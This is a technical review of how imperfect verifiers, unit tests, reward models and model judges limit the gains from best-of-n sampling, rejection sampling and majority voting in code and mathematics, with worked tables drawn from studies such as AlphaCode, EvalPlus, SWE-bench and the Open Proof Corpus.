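Best-of-n accuracy on a single question can fall only if the ROC curve is not concave. Iyengar gives a formula that makes such a decline easy to calculate. Sort the scores into bins from lowest to highest. Let r_c[b] be the probability that a candidate is correct and falls in bin b, r[b] the probability that any candidate falls in bin b, and R_b the probability that a candidate falls in bin b or a lower one (zero below the lowest bin). If best-of-n breaks ties at random, its accuracy is

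P_N = Σ_b (R_b^N − R_{b−1}^N) · r_c[b]/r[b].

The difference in brackets is the probability that b is the highest bin that contains a candidate. All N candidates must fall in bin b or lower, but not all below b. The fraction r_c[b]/r[b] is the precision within the bin.

Consider a question with these probabilities:

| Score | Correct | Wrong | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 14% |
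| Middle | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 83% |
| High | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 25% |

The cumulative probabilities, from the low bin to the high bin, are 0.73, 0.96 and 1. With eight draws, the winner comes from the low bin with probability 0.73⁸ = 0.081, from the middle bin with probability 0.96⁸ − 0.73⁸ = 0.641, and from the high bin with probability 1 − 0.96⁸ = 0.279. Multiplying each probability by the precision of its bin and adding the results gives a 0.61 probability that the winner is correct.

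| Draws | Winner from low bin | From middle bin | From high bin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 4% | 30% |
| 2 | 53% | 39% | 8% | 41% |
| 8 | 8% | 64% | 28% | 61% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 44% | 56% | 50% |
| 60 | <0.1% | 9% | 91% | 30% |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 25% |

Accuracy peaks at eight draws. From 60 draws onwards it is below the 30% that a single unchecked answer would give, even though a batch of that size almost certainly contains a correct candidate. At first, extra draws replace low-scoring winners with middle-scoring ones, which are usually right. Accuracy later falls because further draws replace those winners with high-scoring ones, which are usually wrong.

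The ROC curve has a slope of 0.78 at the origin, then 11, then 0.37. A slope below 1 at the origin means the highest scores are more common among wrong candidates than among correct ones, which is why the limit is lower than the accuracy of a single draw. The area under the whole curve, 0.77, does not reveal this problem.

Rejection sampling avoids the decline only with a suitable cutoff. Accepting middle and high scores gives 74% accuracy with an average of 3.7 draws, which is better than best-of-n achieves at any n. Accepting only high scores takes 25 draws on average and gives 25% accuracy, compared with 46% for best-of-25. When the curve is not concave, the advantage of rejection sampling over best-of-n at the same average number of draws can reverse.

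*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026), which studies questions about cause and effect, also finds that continued gains depend on precision increasing with the score. Whether a real score meets this condition depends on the task. Iyengar tested top-score selection with Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers into one score. On MATH-500, Weaver's selections were correct 86–93% of the time for batches of 4 to 64, compared with roughly 81% for selection with language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they were correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for selection with a single judge call per candidate.

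On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, selecting the top-scoring answer from 16 attempts beat the best of three fixed cutoffs by 4.4 percentage points. This does not contradict the proof that favours rejection sampling, because the proof assumes that the cutoff gets stricter as the budget grows and that sampling continues until the verifier accepts an answer. In this test, the cutoffs stayed the same for every batch size, and a batch with no accepted answer counted as a failure.

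In the same data, the forecast depended heavily on how Iyengar modeled the extreme scores. From six attempts per issue, his forecast for 16 attempts was 2.4 points too high when he used the observed shape of the score distribution, and 7.4 points too low when he assumed bell-shaped tails. Extreme scores pose the same problem on a larger scale in the decline seen with learned reward models.

### Limiting the departure from the generator

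A system may be unable or unwilling to filter its generator's answers as strictly as the limit requires. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses selection under a restriction on how far the submitted answers may depart from the generator's usual ones. The ratio of an answer's probability after selection to its probability before, averaged over submitted answers, must be at most β. The paper calls β "coverage", but it is different from pass@N. Rejection sampling that accepts a share s of candidates makes each accepted answer 1/s times as likely, so it needs a β of at least 1/s, which is also its average number of draws.

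Even with perfect knowledge of which answers are correct, this restriction limits accuracy to p + √(p(1−p)(β−1)), or 100% if that is smaller. The gain over p is the "optimal transport cost", the smallest share of probability that selection has to move from wrong answers to correct ones. With an imperfect verifier, the shortfall from the best possible accuracy is

loss = transport cost × (1 − αJ).

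Here J is Youden's index, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, and α depends on p, s and β. For small β, α is √(p(1−p)/(s(1−s))). For large β, α is p/s, and the loss equals one minus the precision ceiling.

The two cutoffs from the start of this section, with p = 0.1, show how the loss changes:

| β | Best possible accuracy | Lenient cutoff | Loss | Strict cutoff | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
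| 2 | 40% | 32% | 8 points | 29% | 11 points |
| 5 | 70% | 55% | 15 points | 47% | 23 points |
| 10 | 100% | 67% | 33 points | 66% | 34 points |
| 20 | 100% | 67% | 33 points | 85% | 15 points |

At small β the loss grows for both cutoffs, because the best possible accuracy rises faster than the accuracy actually achieved. Mukherjee and colleagues call this the transport regime. In the next range, which they call the policy improvement regime, the loss grows or shrinks depending on whether the verifier accepts more or fewer candidates than are correct. The lenient cutoff accepts 13.5% of candidates when only 10% are correct, so it reaches its maximum accuracy while the best possible accuracy is still rising, and the loss keeps growing. The strict cutoff accepts 5.9%, so its accuracy keeps rising after the best possible accuracy has reached 100%, and the loss shrinks. Beyond this range, in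 the saturation regime, increasing β has no further effect.

They describe the final plateau as set by Youden's index, but the index alone can rank verifiers wrongly. The index is 0.85 for the lenient cutoff and 0.49 for the strict one, but the strict cutoff ends with less than half the loss of the lenient one. At large β the ratio t/f matters, as it does in the lower left corner of the ROC curve.

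Plain rejection sampling breaks the restriction when β is below 1/s. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore propose a version that sometimes accepts candidates the verifier rejected, which keeps the submitted answers closer to the generator's. In tests with Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-14B, averaged over 5,000 runs, the modified method's losses followed the predicted three-part shape. With the smaller model and large β, it needed about eight draws per answer with the imperfect verifier and about six with the ground truth.

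The theory assumes that s, the share of candidates the verifier accepts on a given question, is known. Because s is usually unknown when the model is in use, the paper also tests the method with incorrect values of s, and finds that accuracy varies with the guess. With a guess of 100%, the method is the same as plain rejection sampling.

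## How far can resampling against unit tests improve code?

Unit tests only accept or reject programs, so the success rate of resampling against them levels off at the fraction of passing programs that are correct. Measuring that fraction requires a stricter check than the original tests, so researchers have inspected programs by hand and run much larger test suites.

### Wrong programs that pass

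AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming competitions, relied on resampling at a very large scale. It generated many programs per problem, discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted at most ten. A problem counted as solved if any submission passed the hidden tests.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) audits such grading tests, including those in APPS, an older set of programming problems, and CodeContests, the researchers' own dataset. They audited CodeContests both before and after improving its tests. For each dataset, they picked 50 problems that a one-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode had solved according to the tests, and examined one passing program per problem by hand.

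| Dataset | Tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not measured |
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, improved tests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The model made 200 attempts at each HumanEval problem, 10,000 at each APPS problem and a million at each CodeContests problem. The share of wrong programs is therefore roughly how often heavy resampling would have led to a wrong submission on these problems.

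To improve the CodeContests tests, the researchers made small random changes to existing inputs, such as adding one to a number or swapping characters in a string. They ran 30 correct human solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They also dropped validation and test problems that still had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all expected the same output, since a program that always prints "YES" could pass those. In a sample of 50 programs that passed the new tests, two were wrong, an error rate of 4% with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 14%. Another 42% were correct but too slow for the contest's limits.

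Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, did similar work on HumanEval. Their tool, EvalPlus, has ChatGPT propose difficult inputs for a task and then alters them without changing their type. It runs each candidate program and a reference solution on every input, and any difference in output counts as a failure. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per task, compared with 9.6 in the original by their count. The original tests accepted one program that was supposed to return the sorted common elements of two lists. It sorted the elements but then converted the result to a set, which does not keep the order.

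Across 26 models, the extended tests lowered pass@k, with the largest drop ranging from 19.3% to 28.9% depending on k. They also changed the ranking, as two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests now scored higher.

The number of tests is a poor guide to their quality. Liu and colleagues also built a reduced suite of 16 tests per task that worked almost as well as the full suite of 764. They chose tests that together run the same branches of the code, catch the same deliberately planted bugs and reject the same wrong programs from other models.

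### The limit for weaker models

Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, as the verifier for selecting programs, and the extended EvalPlus tests as the ground truth for grading them. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

For each model, they estimated the accuracy it would reach with unlimited samples, which is the share of passing programs that also pass the extended tests. Weaker models had lower limits on both benchmarks, and the pattern held across model families. They compared these limits with the accuracy of a single program from GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study. For example, if GPT-4o solved 87% of tasks on the first attempt, a model whose passing programs were correct 80% of the time could not match it with any number of samples. Many of the weaker models had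 limits below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

Most of the effect comes from poor tests on a large minority of tasks. The original tests had a precision below 90% on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis and on 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks. The gap between weak and strong models was wider on these tasks.

Some of the limits are uncertain because a model may never produce a passing program for a task, so there is no way to measure how often its passing programs are correct. Stroebl and colleagues drew 1,000 programs per HumanEval task from one weak model, Command Light, but for a substantial fraction of the tasks, none passed. They therefore also calculated bounds by assuming that the model's passing programs on those tasks would be all correct or all wrong.

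The extended tests also have faults. On 28 MBPP tasks, every program from every model that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mostly because the output comparison did not work for very large numbers. Stroebl and colleagues removed these tasks to avoid counting correct programs as wrong. This is cautious because it would also remove any task whose original tests were so weak that they accepted only wrong programs. They removed a further 14 HumanEval and 29 MBPP tasks on which some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones, and report that this made little difference to the results. With those tasks removed, the experiment provides almost no evidence about tests that reject correct code.

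### Adding a cost for bugs

In a second experiment, Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct submission a reward of 1, no submission a reward of 0 and a wrong submission a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They took 200 programs per HumanEval task, shuffled them 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for each maximum number of attempts from 1 to 200.

When bugs carried no penalty, resampling produced the usual gains. When the penalty for accepting a buggy program was four times the reward for accepting a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. At that penalty, an attempt is worthwhile only if a program it gets accepted has at least an 80% chance of being correct, and programs accepted on later attempts fell below that threshold. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice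 was to make no attempts. Additional attempts changed GPT-4o's results little because it solved most tasks immediately or not at all.

Among the programs that passed the unit tests, the share that were wrong rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B, but much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command families. Many more attempts were therefore worthwhile for those families, especially when bugs did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues say they found no intuitive reason for the difference between models.

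Nobody knows which of these costs is realistic. The cost of a security bug in deployed software might be far higher than 8, while a programmer who reviews every line of code before using it might lose only a few minutes to a bug.

### What the faulty programs look like

Stroebl and colleagues read ten of the programs that passed the original tests and failed the extended ones. Some had errors in their logic, and some failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list. Others used a correct method but ran out of time on large inputs. In a few cases the task was ambiguous. One HumanEval task leaves unclear whether an empty list should produce an empty list or an error, and the extended tests accept only the empty list. So some of the programs counted as wrong in these experiments might be acceptable to a user.

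They also asked models to follow simple style rules, such as a naming convention, a maximum line length or a comment on every line. Programs that passed only the original tests broke these rules more often than fully correct ones, for all models and all four rules. Hard tasks may explain part of this difference, if they lead to both more hidden bugs and untidier code. Either way, selecting programs by unit tests doesn't filter out style violations, because the tests check only the output.

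It is unclear how far these results apply to current practice. The tasks are short, self-contained functions, the strongest model dates from 2024, and people wrote the tests. Stroebl and colleagues did not check whether the models had seen the benchmark tasks in training or try to repair programs after selection. The low numbers of attempts depend on these conditions, but the argument for a ceiling does not.

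### Do stronger models produce more false positives or fewer?

A weaker model's passing programs can be wrong more often than a stronger model's, even if fewer of its wrong programs pass, because its solve rate is lower. Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models' passing programs are wrong more often. Iyengar used their released programs and test results to show that stronger models' wrong programs pass more often, and calls this a replication, although it is a different result. Across 17 models on HumanEval, ranking the models by the share of their wrong programs that pass gives almost the same order as ranking them by solve rate, with a rank correlation of 0.97. On MBPP, the correlation is 0.95 across ten models.

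This example uses the rates he measured for Vicuna-7B (1.5%) and GPT-4o (31%). It assumes that their solve rates are 10% and 87%, respectively, and that the tests accept every correct program. Each model writes 1,000 programs.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 870 |
| Wrong, but passes | 14 | 40 |
| Wrong and fails | 886 | 90 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 1.5% | 31% |
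| Passing programs that are wrong | 12% | 4% |

Most of the weak model's mistakes are obvious enough for any test to catch. The strong model makes few obvious mistakes, so subtle ones make up much of its total. The strong model's passing programs are still more reliable here, but the weak model's would be more reliable if it solved more than about a quarter of the tasks.

If both models instead solve a task 10% of the time and the two rates stay the same, the weak model's ceiling on that task is 88% and the strong model's is 26%. The rates may well differ on harder tasks, but the example shows why a fixed set of tests can become less adequate as people give stronger models harder work.

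Iyengar's result may also explain the difference in the reward curves. Take a strong model that solves 80% of tasks with probability 0.95 and the rest with probability 0.05, and suppose 30% of its wrong programs pass. Compare it with a weak model that solves half of the tasks with probability 0.5 and the rest with probability 0.05, and suppose only 3% of its wrong programs pass. The precision of a program first accepted on each draw is then as follows:

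| Draw | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 93% |
| 2 | 46% | 90% |
| 3 | 18% | 85% |
| 4 | 15% | 80% |
| Limit | 15% | 64% |

After one draw, the strong model has solved nearly all the tasks it can, and its wrong programs often pass the tests on the rest. The weak model still has many solvable tasks left, and few of its wrong programs pass. With a penalty of 4, the strong model should stop after one draw and the weak model after four. With a penalty of 1, more draws are always worthwhile for the weak model. These numbers are invented, and a proper check would need the rates for each model and task.

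A stronger generator's wrong answers can pass a verifier more often, but if the verifier gives scores, a stricter threshold can offset this. Iyengar compared Llama-3.1-70B with the 8B version on MATH-500, using 19 reward models with a fixed threshold for each. The larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19. When he reset the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only nine, which is what chance would produce. Unit tests have no such threshold, so offsetting the effect requires better tests.

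Resampling keeps helping over more samples when the tests reject nearly all wrong programs, as the public tests in CodeContests do on most problems. In a simulation based on measured rates for these tests, Iyengar's planning method solved 2.9% of problems with a budget equal to four samples from an 8B model, and 15.3% with a budget equal to 256. Most of the problems it still failed were ones that none of the generators ever solved.

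### Repairs to real repositories

In SWE-bench, a model receives a software repository and a problem report, and writes a patch. The project's own developers wrote the tests to maintain the software, not to judge unfamiliar solutions.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that SWE-bench's test-based scoring accepts wrong patches in two ways. First, running only the test files that the developers' own fix changed noticeably inflates the results, because a patch can break something elsewhere in the project. Second, some patches pass all the developers' tests and are still incorrect. The study recommends particular care with patches that change the program's behaviour in ways the developers' fix did not. It also recommends that maintainers check passing patches and filter out the wrong ones, as is common in research on automated program repair.

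Correct patches can fail too. Some projects have tests for coding conventions, which would reject a patch that works but breaks a formatting rule. The study suggests running all developer tests by default but leaving out the convention tests when only the code's behaviour matters. When a problem report is vague, a patch may also fail because it follows a reasonable reading of the report that the tests do not allow. Liu and colleagues describe the same problem in short programming tasks. They added explicit input conditions, such as requiring a number to be positive, so that their tests would not penalise a program for its behaviour on meaningless inputs.

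A test that rejects correct code usually just requires drawing more samples when it is used for selection, but it lowers the measured success rate when it is used for grading. Iyengar analyzed 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified and found that 26 of the 500 issues were not resolved by any of them. Some of these issues may be too hard for current systems, and some may have tests that reject correct patches, but pass rates alone don't show which are which.

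False rejections also matter in selection when the budget allows only a few attempts. Iyengar studied repair attempts by an agent from R2E-Gym, a project that released many attempts per issue along with scores from a verifier, a language model that reads patches without running them. A single unchecked attempt resolved 32.5% of the issues. When he submitted that attempt only if its score was above 0.5, the rate fell to 25.1%. The verifier therefore accepted about 77% of correct patches and rejected the rest, with no second attempt to replace them. A stricter verifier becomes useful with several attempts per issue, and the right threshold depends on the number of attempts.

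These figures use the benchmark's tests as the ground truth. If some passing patches are wrong, the true success rates are lower, and a verifier that correctly rejected one of those patches would be marked wrong.

### Tests that a model writes

Outside benchmarks, a system often has to select programs without a good set of human-written tests. A language model can write the tests instead. CodeMonkeys and R2E-Gym, two projects from 2025, make many attempts at each repair. According to Iyengar's summary, they select among the results using generated tests or verifiers that do not run the code.

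The expected output is the hardest part of a test to obtain. EvalPlus has a model write inputs but takes the outputs from a reference solution. CodeContests takes them from 30 correct human programs. A new task comes with neither, so the model has to work out the expected output itself and may make the same mistake it made in its programs.

Suppose a task is ambiguous and a model reads it correctly 70% of the time, both when it writes a program and when it writes a test. Its programs have no other faults, and a test accepts only programs based on the same reading, so a wrong test rejects every correct program. If the system writes one test and resamples until a program passes, the final program is correct exactly when the test is. That happens 70% of the time, the same rate as for a single program without any test. Model-written tests can still catch careless errors that the model does not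 repeat, but they do little to prevent a consistent misunderstanding.

Stroebl and colleagues used only human-written tests and left model-written ones as an open question. They expect that model-written tests would add false rejections and could widen the gap between weak and strong models, because test quality would then vary from model to model.

Functional majority voting does not need expected outputs. It runs all candidate programs on the same inputs and selects the one whose outputs agree most with those of the others. This works if the correct behaviour is the most common one. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) reports how the correct behaviour ranked by frequency on 28 difficult programming problems. It ranked first on ten of them, but on none of the nine hardest. Voting did well when the correct behaviour ranked first, did much worse when it ranked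 second, and could not find it when it ranked third or lower.

### Varying the strength of the tests

Yoshiyama and colleagues also measured directly how resampling depends on the quality of the tests. They kept the problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming-competition collection, that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solved at least once in 512 attempts but less than 70% of the time. Each problem has about three public tests and 38 private ones, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

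The researchers compared seven verifiers. One accepted every program, one used the public tests, one used the private tests, and one used both. For the other three, the researchers chose tests for each problem that together rejected as close as possible to 25%, 50% or 75% of the model's wrong programs. Some of the inputs for these tests came from Qwen3-8B. The researchers got the expected outputs by running programs they already knew to be correct, and kept an input only if all of those programs gave the same output. About 1.5 tests per problem were enough for the 75% verifier, because the researchers chose them knowing which wrong programs each test rejected.

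The model wrote eight programs per problem, and the score was the share of accepted programs that were correct, or zero if the verifier accepted none. Drawing more programs helped mainly when the verifier was strong. The paper lists each problem's solve rate, so the ceiling formula gives the limit of unlimited resampling at each verifier strength. The calculation below assumes that the verifier accepts every correct program and rejects the stated share of wrong ones on every problem. The 95% row is hypothetical.

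| Wrong programs rejected | Limit, all 28 problems | Limit, 19 easier problems | Limit, 9 hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 38% | 2% |
| 25% | 31% | 44% | 3% |
| 50% | 37% | 52% | 4% |
| 75% | 47% | 66% | 8% |
| 95% | 69% | 89% | 27% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Resampling against a verifier that rejects 75% of wrong programs gives less than twice the success rate of a single unchecked program. More than half of the remaining possible improvement comes only after the verifier rejects 95% of wrong programs. On the hardest problem, where one program in 500 is correct, such a verifier still limits the success rate to below 4%.

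Yoshiyama and colleagues propose changing the generator instead. In their method, one copy of the model invents practice problems related to the target problem and writes a reference program for each, and another copy trains on them. The training does not use the target problem's tests. The method had the best average score with every verifier, and it raised the score by 35 percentage points with no verifier.

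The comparison behind this advantage does not count the computation used for training. Training runs for 50 steps, each with eight attempts at each of 48 practice problems, or 19,200 attempts for a single target problem. Most of the improvement came in the first ten steps, which took 3,840 attempts. When the tests are good, plain resampling with the same computation would have a high chance of finding even a rare correct program. On the nine hardest problems, training barely helped, and with the strongest verifiers it did slightly worse than sampling from the original model.

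## How much of the available gain is lost in mathematics without formal proofs?

Candidate programs can be tested by running them, but solutions to mathematics problems usually have no equivalent test, so the system has to choose among them by counting votes or by asking another model for scores. Brown and colleagues measured how much of the available gain these methods lose, and later studies have reused their samples.

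"Large Language Monkeys" took 128 random problems each from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and drew 10,000 solutions per problem from the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3-Instruct. A solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the reference. The paper then compared three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. The reward model ranked high on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a leaderboard that tests whether such models prefer the better of two answers. That ability determines best-of-2 accuracy, but does little to predict which of 10,000 solutions will get the highest score.

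All three methods improved at first and levelled off by about 100 samples. For the 8B model on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000, while the method that improved most over that range went from 40.5% to 41.4%. Iyengar finds that a majority vote over the same samples stays near 43%. A single solution is right 27% of the time, so 10,000 samples could have raised accuracy by 71 percentage points. Voting raised it by 16, so more than three quarters of the available gain was lost.

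Some of that 98% may be luck, because a faulty solution can end in the right number. If this happens once in 1,000 tries, the chance of at least one such solution in 10,000 tries is above 99.99%. To check for this, Brown and colleagues read 105 of the 8B model's GSM8K solutions that had matched the reference answer, and found sound reasoning in 96. Of the 15 solutions from problems the model solves at most 10% of the time, 11 were sound, one was not, and three were for a problem whose reference answer was wrong. The 70B model never gave that wrong answer in 10,000 tries, so the problem is its only recorded failure.

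A careful reader could therefore have recognised most of the rare correct solutions on GSM8K. The check did not cover MATH, where models, especially very weak ones, may reach correct answers by luck more often. Pythia-160M, for example, went from 0.27% coverage on MATH with one sample to 57% with 10,000.

### Where the coverage power law comes from

Brown and colleagues found that coverage c after k samples often follows a simple curve:

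−log c ≈ a · k^(−b),

where a and b are positive constants fitted to each model and benchmark. When coverage is high, −log c is almost equal to the share of problems still unsolved, so that share shrinks as a power of k. This is surprising, because the probability of failing k times on a single problem is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, resolve the puzzle. Using the Pythia models' solutions to the 128 MATH problems, they confirm that failure does shrink exponentially on each problem. The power law appears only in the average, and it comes from the spread of solve rates. After k samples, the unsolved problems are mostly those with a solve rate below about 1/k, so progress depends on how many problems have very low rates. If the density of solve rates near zero is C · p^(b−1), then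 for large k

−log c ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function. They also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the average implies this density near zero.

The simplest case is a benchmark whose problems have solve rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. After k samples, the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after ten and 1% after a hundred. By comparison, a single problem with a 50% solve rate goes unsolved only 0.1% of the time after ten samples.

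MATH has more problems with success rates near zero than this. If the power law holds between the two coverage figures for the 8B model, b is about 0.54, and cutting the unsolved share tenfold takes about 70 times as many samples. The law eventually breaks down if the model can never solve some problems, because coverage then levels off below 100%.

The spread of solve rates also explains why selection fails to keep up with coverage. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage grows by about 20 of the 128 problems, and most of those 20 have solve rates between one in 100 and one in 10,000. At a solve rate of one in 1,000, a verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions must accept at most about one in 1,100 wrong ones to reach a precision ceiling of 50%. Rarer solutions require the verifier to accept an even smaller share of wrong ones.

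### Why voting cannot recover a rare answer

As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of majority voting on a benchmark approaches the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is correct.

Suppose 20% of a model's samples on a problem give the correct answer. If no wrong answer makes up more than 2%, a vote over 100 samples is almost always right. If one wrong answer makes up 30%, the vote is right about 8% of the time with 100 samples, which is worse than submitting a single sample, and almost never right with 1,000.

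As the number of votes grows, majority voting becomes certain to succeed or fail on each problem, depending on whether the correct answer is the model's most common one. A few dozen to a few hundred samples are usually enough to show which answer is most common, and further samples don't change the result. Weighting votes by a reward model's score helps only if the correct answer scores high enough to make up for its lower frequency. If the correct answer makes up 1% of samples and a wrong one 30%, the correct answer needs an average score more than 30 times as high to win.

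### Flipping the verifier's verdicts

The experiments on MATH compare whole methods, so they don't isolate the effect of verifier errors. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, kept the samples fixed and changed only the verifier. The one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions. The verifier compared each answer with the reference answer, and Hou then reversed a random share of its verdicts.

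| How the system chose among 32 answers | Accuracy | Share of available gain |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 57% |
| Majority vote, no verifier | 45.5% | 44% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% | 14% |
| Check of the answer's format only | 21.3% | 1% |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% | 0% |
| No selection | 20.9% | 0% |

With 10% of verdicts flipped, the precision ceiling would be 70% if every question had the average solve rate of 20.9%. The measured accuracy is only 53% because solve rates vary. More samples would hardly help, because even on a question the model never solves, there is already a 97% chance that at least one of 32 wrong answers passes.

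The format check fails because nearly all answers pass it, including wrong ones. In a separate test of the same model and prompt, 94.2% of answers had the required format and 18.3% were correct. Discarding badly formatted answers could raise the share of correct ones to at most 19.4%.

Random flips are easier to handle than most real errors. Hou's verifier can give different verdicts on two samples with the same wrong answer, so a system could detect many of the errors by counting how often each distinct answer passes. A reward model or a model judge is more likely to repeat the same mistake whenever a particular wrong answer appears. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the number of errors, but not of how they are distributed across answers.

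Hou also used the same verifiers to train the model. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement from exact verdicts, while selection kept 57%. Random errors largely cancel out in training because it averages over many verdicts, whereas selection submits a single answer, so any error in choosing it counts in full. Rewarding only the format kept 30% and 16% of the improvement, because averaging does not remove an error that is the same every time.

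### Answers that took more attempts

Human graders can also check what a real verifier has accepted. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight responses to each problem, and a program accepted those whose final answer matched the reference. The researchers grouped problems by the number of attempts needed to get both an accepted and a rejected response. Three mathematics PhDs graded 100 accepted responses from each group without knowing which group a response came from. Two language models graded 1,000 from each group.

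| Attempts needed | Wrong, according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | According to Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The ceiling formula predicts this pattern when difficulty varies, because problems that need more attempts tend to have lower solve rates. With 100 responses per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is too large to be. The error rate on easy problems in general is probably lower than 28%, because the first group excludes problems on which both of the first two responses passed. Only one person graded each response, so how often graders would have disagreed is unknown.

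The model judges found between a quarter and about half as many errors as the people did. A team that used either model to audit its data would greatly overestimate the verifier's reliability.

Wrong reference answers do more harm as the number of samples grows. In another test, the researchers replaced the reference answer with "0" for 20% of the training problems. Llama-3.1-8B matched the false answer in 4.3% of cases with two responses per problem and in 28.1% with 16.

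A response passes this verifier only if its final answer matches the reference. Most of the errors people found must therefore be wrong reference answers or, as in several of the study's examples, right answers with unsound reasoning. Checking the final answer cannot detect unsound reasoning, and a problem that asks for a proof may have no final answer to check.

### Choosing among written proofs

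*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges marked the proofs as correct or incorrect. All of them had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or been finalists in their countries' selection for it. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who worked separately and agreed 90.4% of the time. If the judges' errors are independent, each judge is wrong about 5% of the time.

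Some problems in the corpus have a final answer, which makes it possible to measure how often a correct answer comes with a valid proof. Three of the models had similar final-answer accuracy, but requiring a valid proof reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. For o3, a verifier that checked only final answers would have accepted an invalid proof roughly three times in ten. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and 109 of those came from o3.

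To test selection, Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each problem and then judge them itself. They tried four methods:

- mark each proof as correct or incorrect and submit any that passes
- score each proof from 0 to 7 and submit the highest
- compare proofs in pairs in a knockout tournament
- pair proofs over several rounds and compute a rating for each from the results, which takes more comparisons

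A single proof was correct 26% of the time. The standard methods, marking and scoring, raised this to 36%, and the best ranking method, the rating tournament, raised it to 47%. Marking and scoring stopped improving after five proofs, while both ranking methods were still improving at eight. On the 60 problems where people had graded all eight proofs, the ranking methods led by about ten points, or only about six problems. They also led on the larger set of 134 problems.

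The difference probably arises because marking leaves several accepted proofs tied, and a coarse score often does too. A direct comparison can separate two proofs with the same mark.

Marking does much worse than the judge's average accuracy would suggest. In a separate test, o4-mini judged its own proofs correctly 81.3% of the time. If every problem had a solve rate of 26% and the judge erred equally often on correct and incorrect proofs, the precision ceiling would be about 60%. Part of the shortfall comes from problems where all eight proofs were wrong. The judge may also make more errors on harder problems.

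Using the same model to write and judge proofs adds to the loss. Three of the four models tested this way were least accurate when judging their own proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, correctly judged 79.4% of its own proofs and 91.6% of o3's.

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 29 problems with 16 proofs each from o3. Only 14 of the problems (48%) have at least one correct proof, so even a perfect judge could not select a correct proof for the rest.

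### How far have stronger models narrowed the gap?

Judges improved quickly in 2025. On 292 proofs from the corpus, a majority of five verdicts from GPT-4.1 agreed with the human label 60.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for o4-mini and 90.8% for GPT-5. The human labels also contain errors. If those are independent of GPT-5's errors, its agreement rate corresponds to a true error rate of about 5%, the same as a human judge's.

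Mahdavi and colleagues show why accuracy on this test can be misleading. They wrote a rule that marks a proof incorrect if the problem contains the word "triangle", and otherwise marks it correct only if the proof contains a line of three dashes. This rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It works because models often fail at geometry and because the OpenAI models that write more correct proofs separate sections with dashes. A small classifier trained on numerical summaries of the texts reached 75%.

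Neither shortcut would help a judge choose among one model's proofs, because they all answer the same problem and usually share the same formatting habits. A judge that relies on such cues can do well on a mixed set of proofs and still choose badly among eight attempts at one problem.

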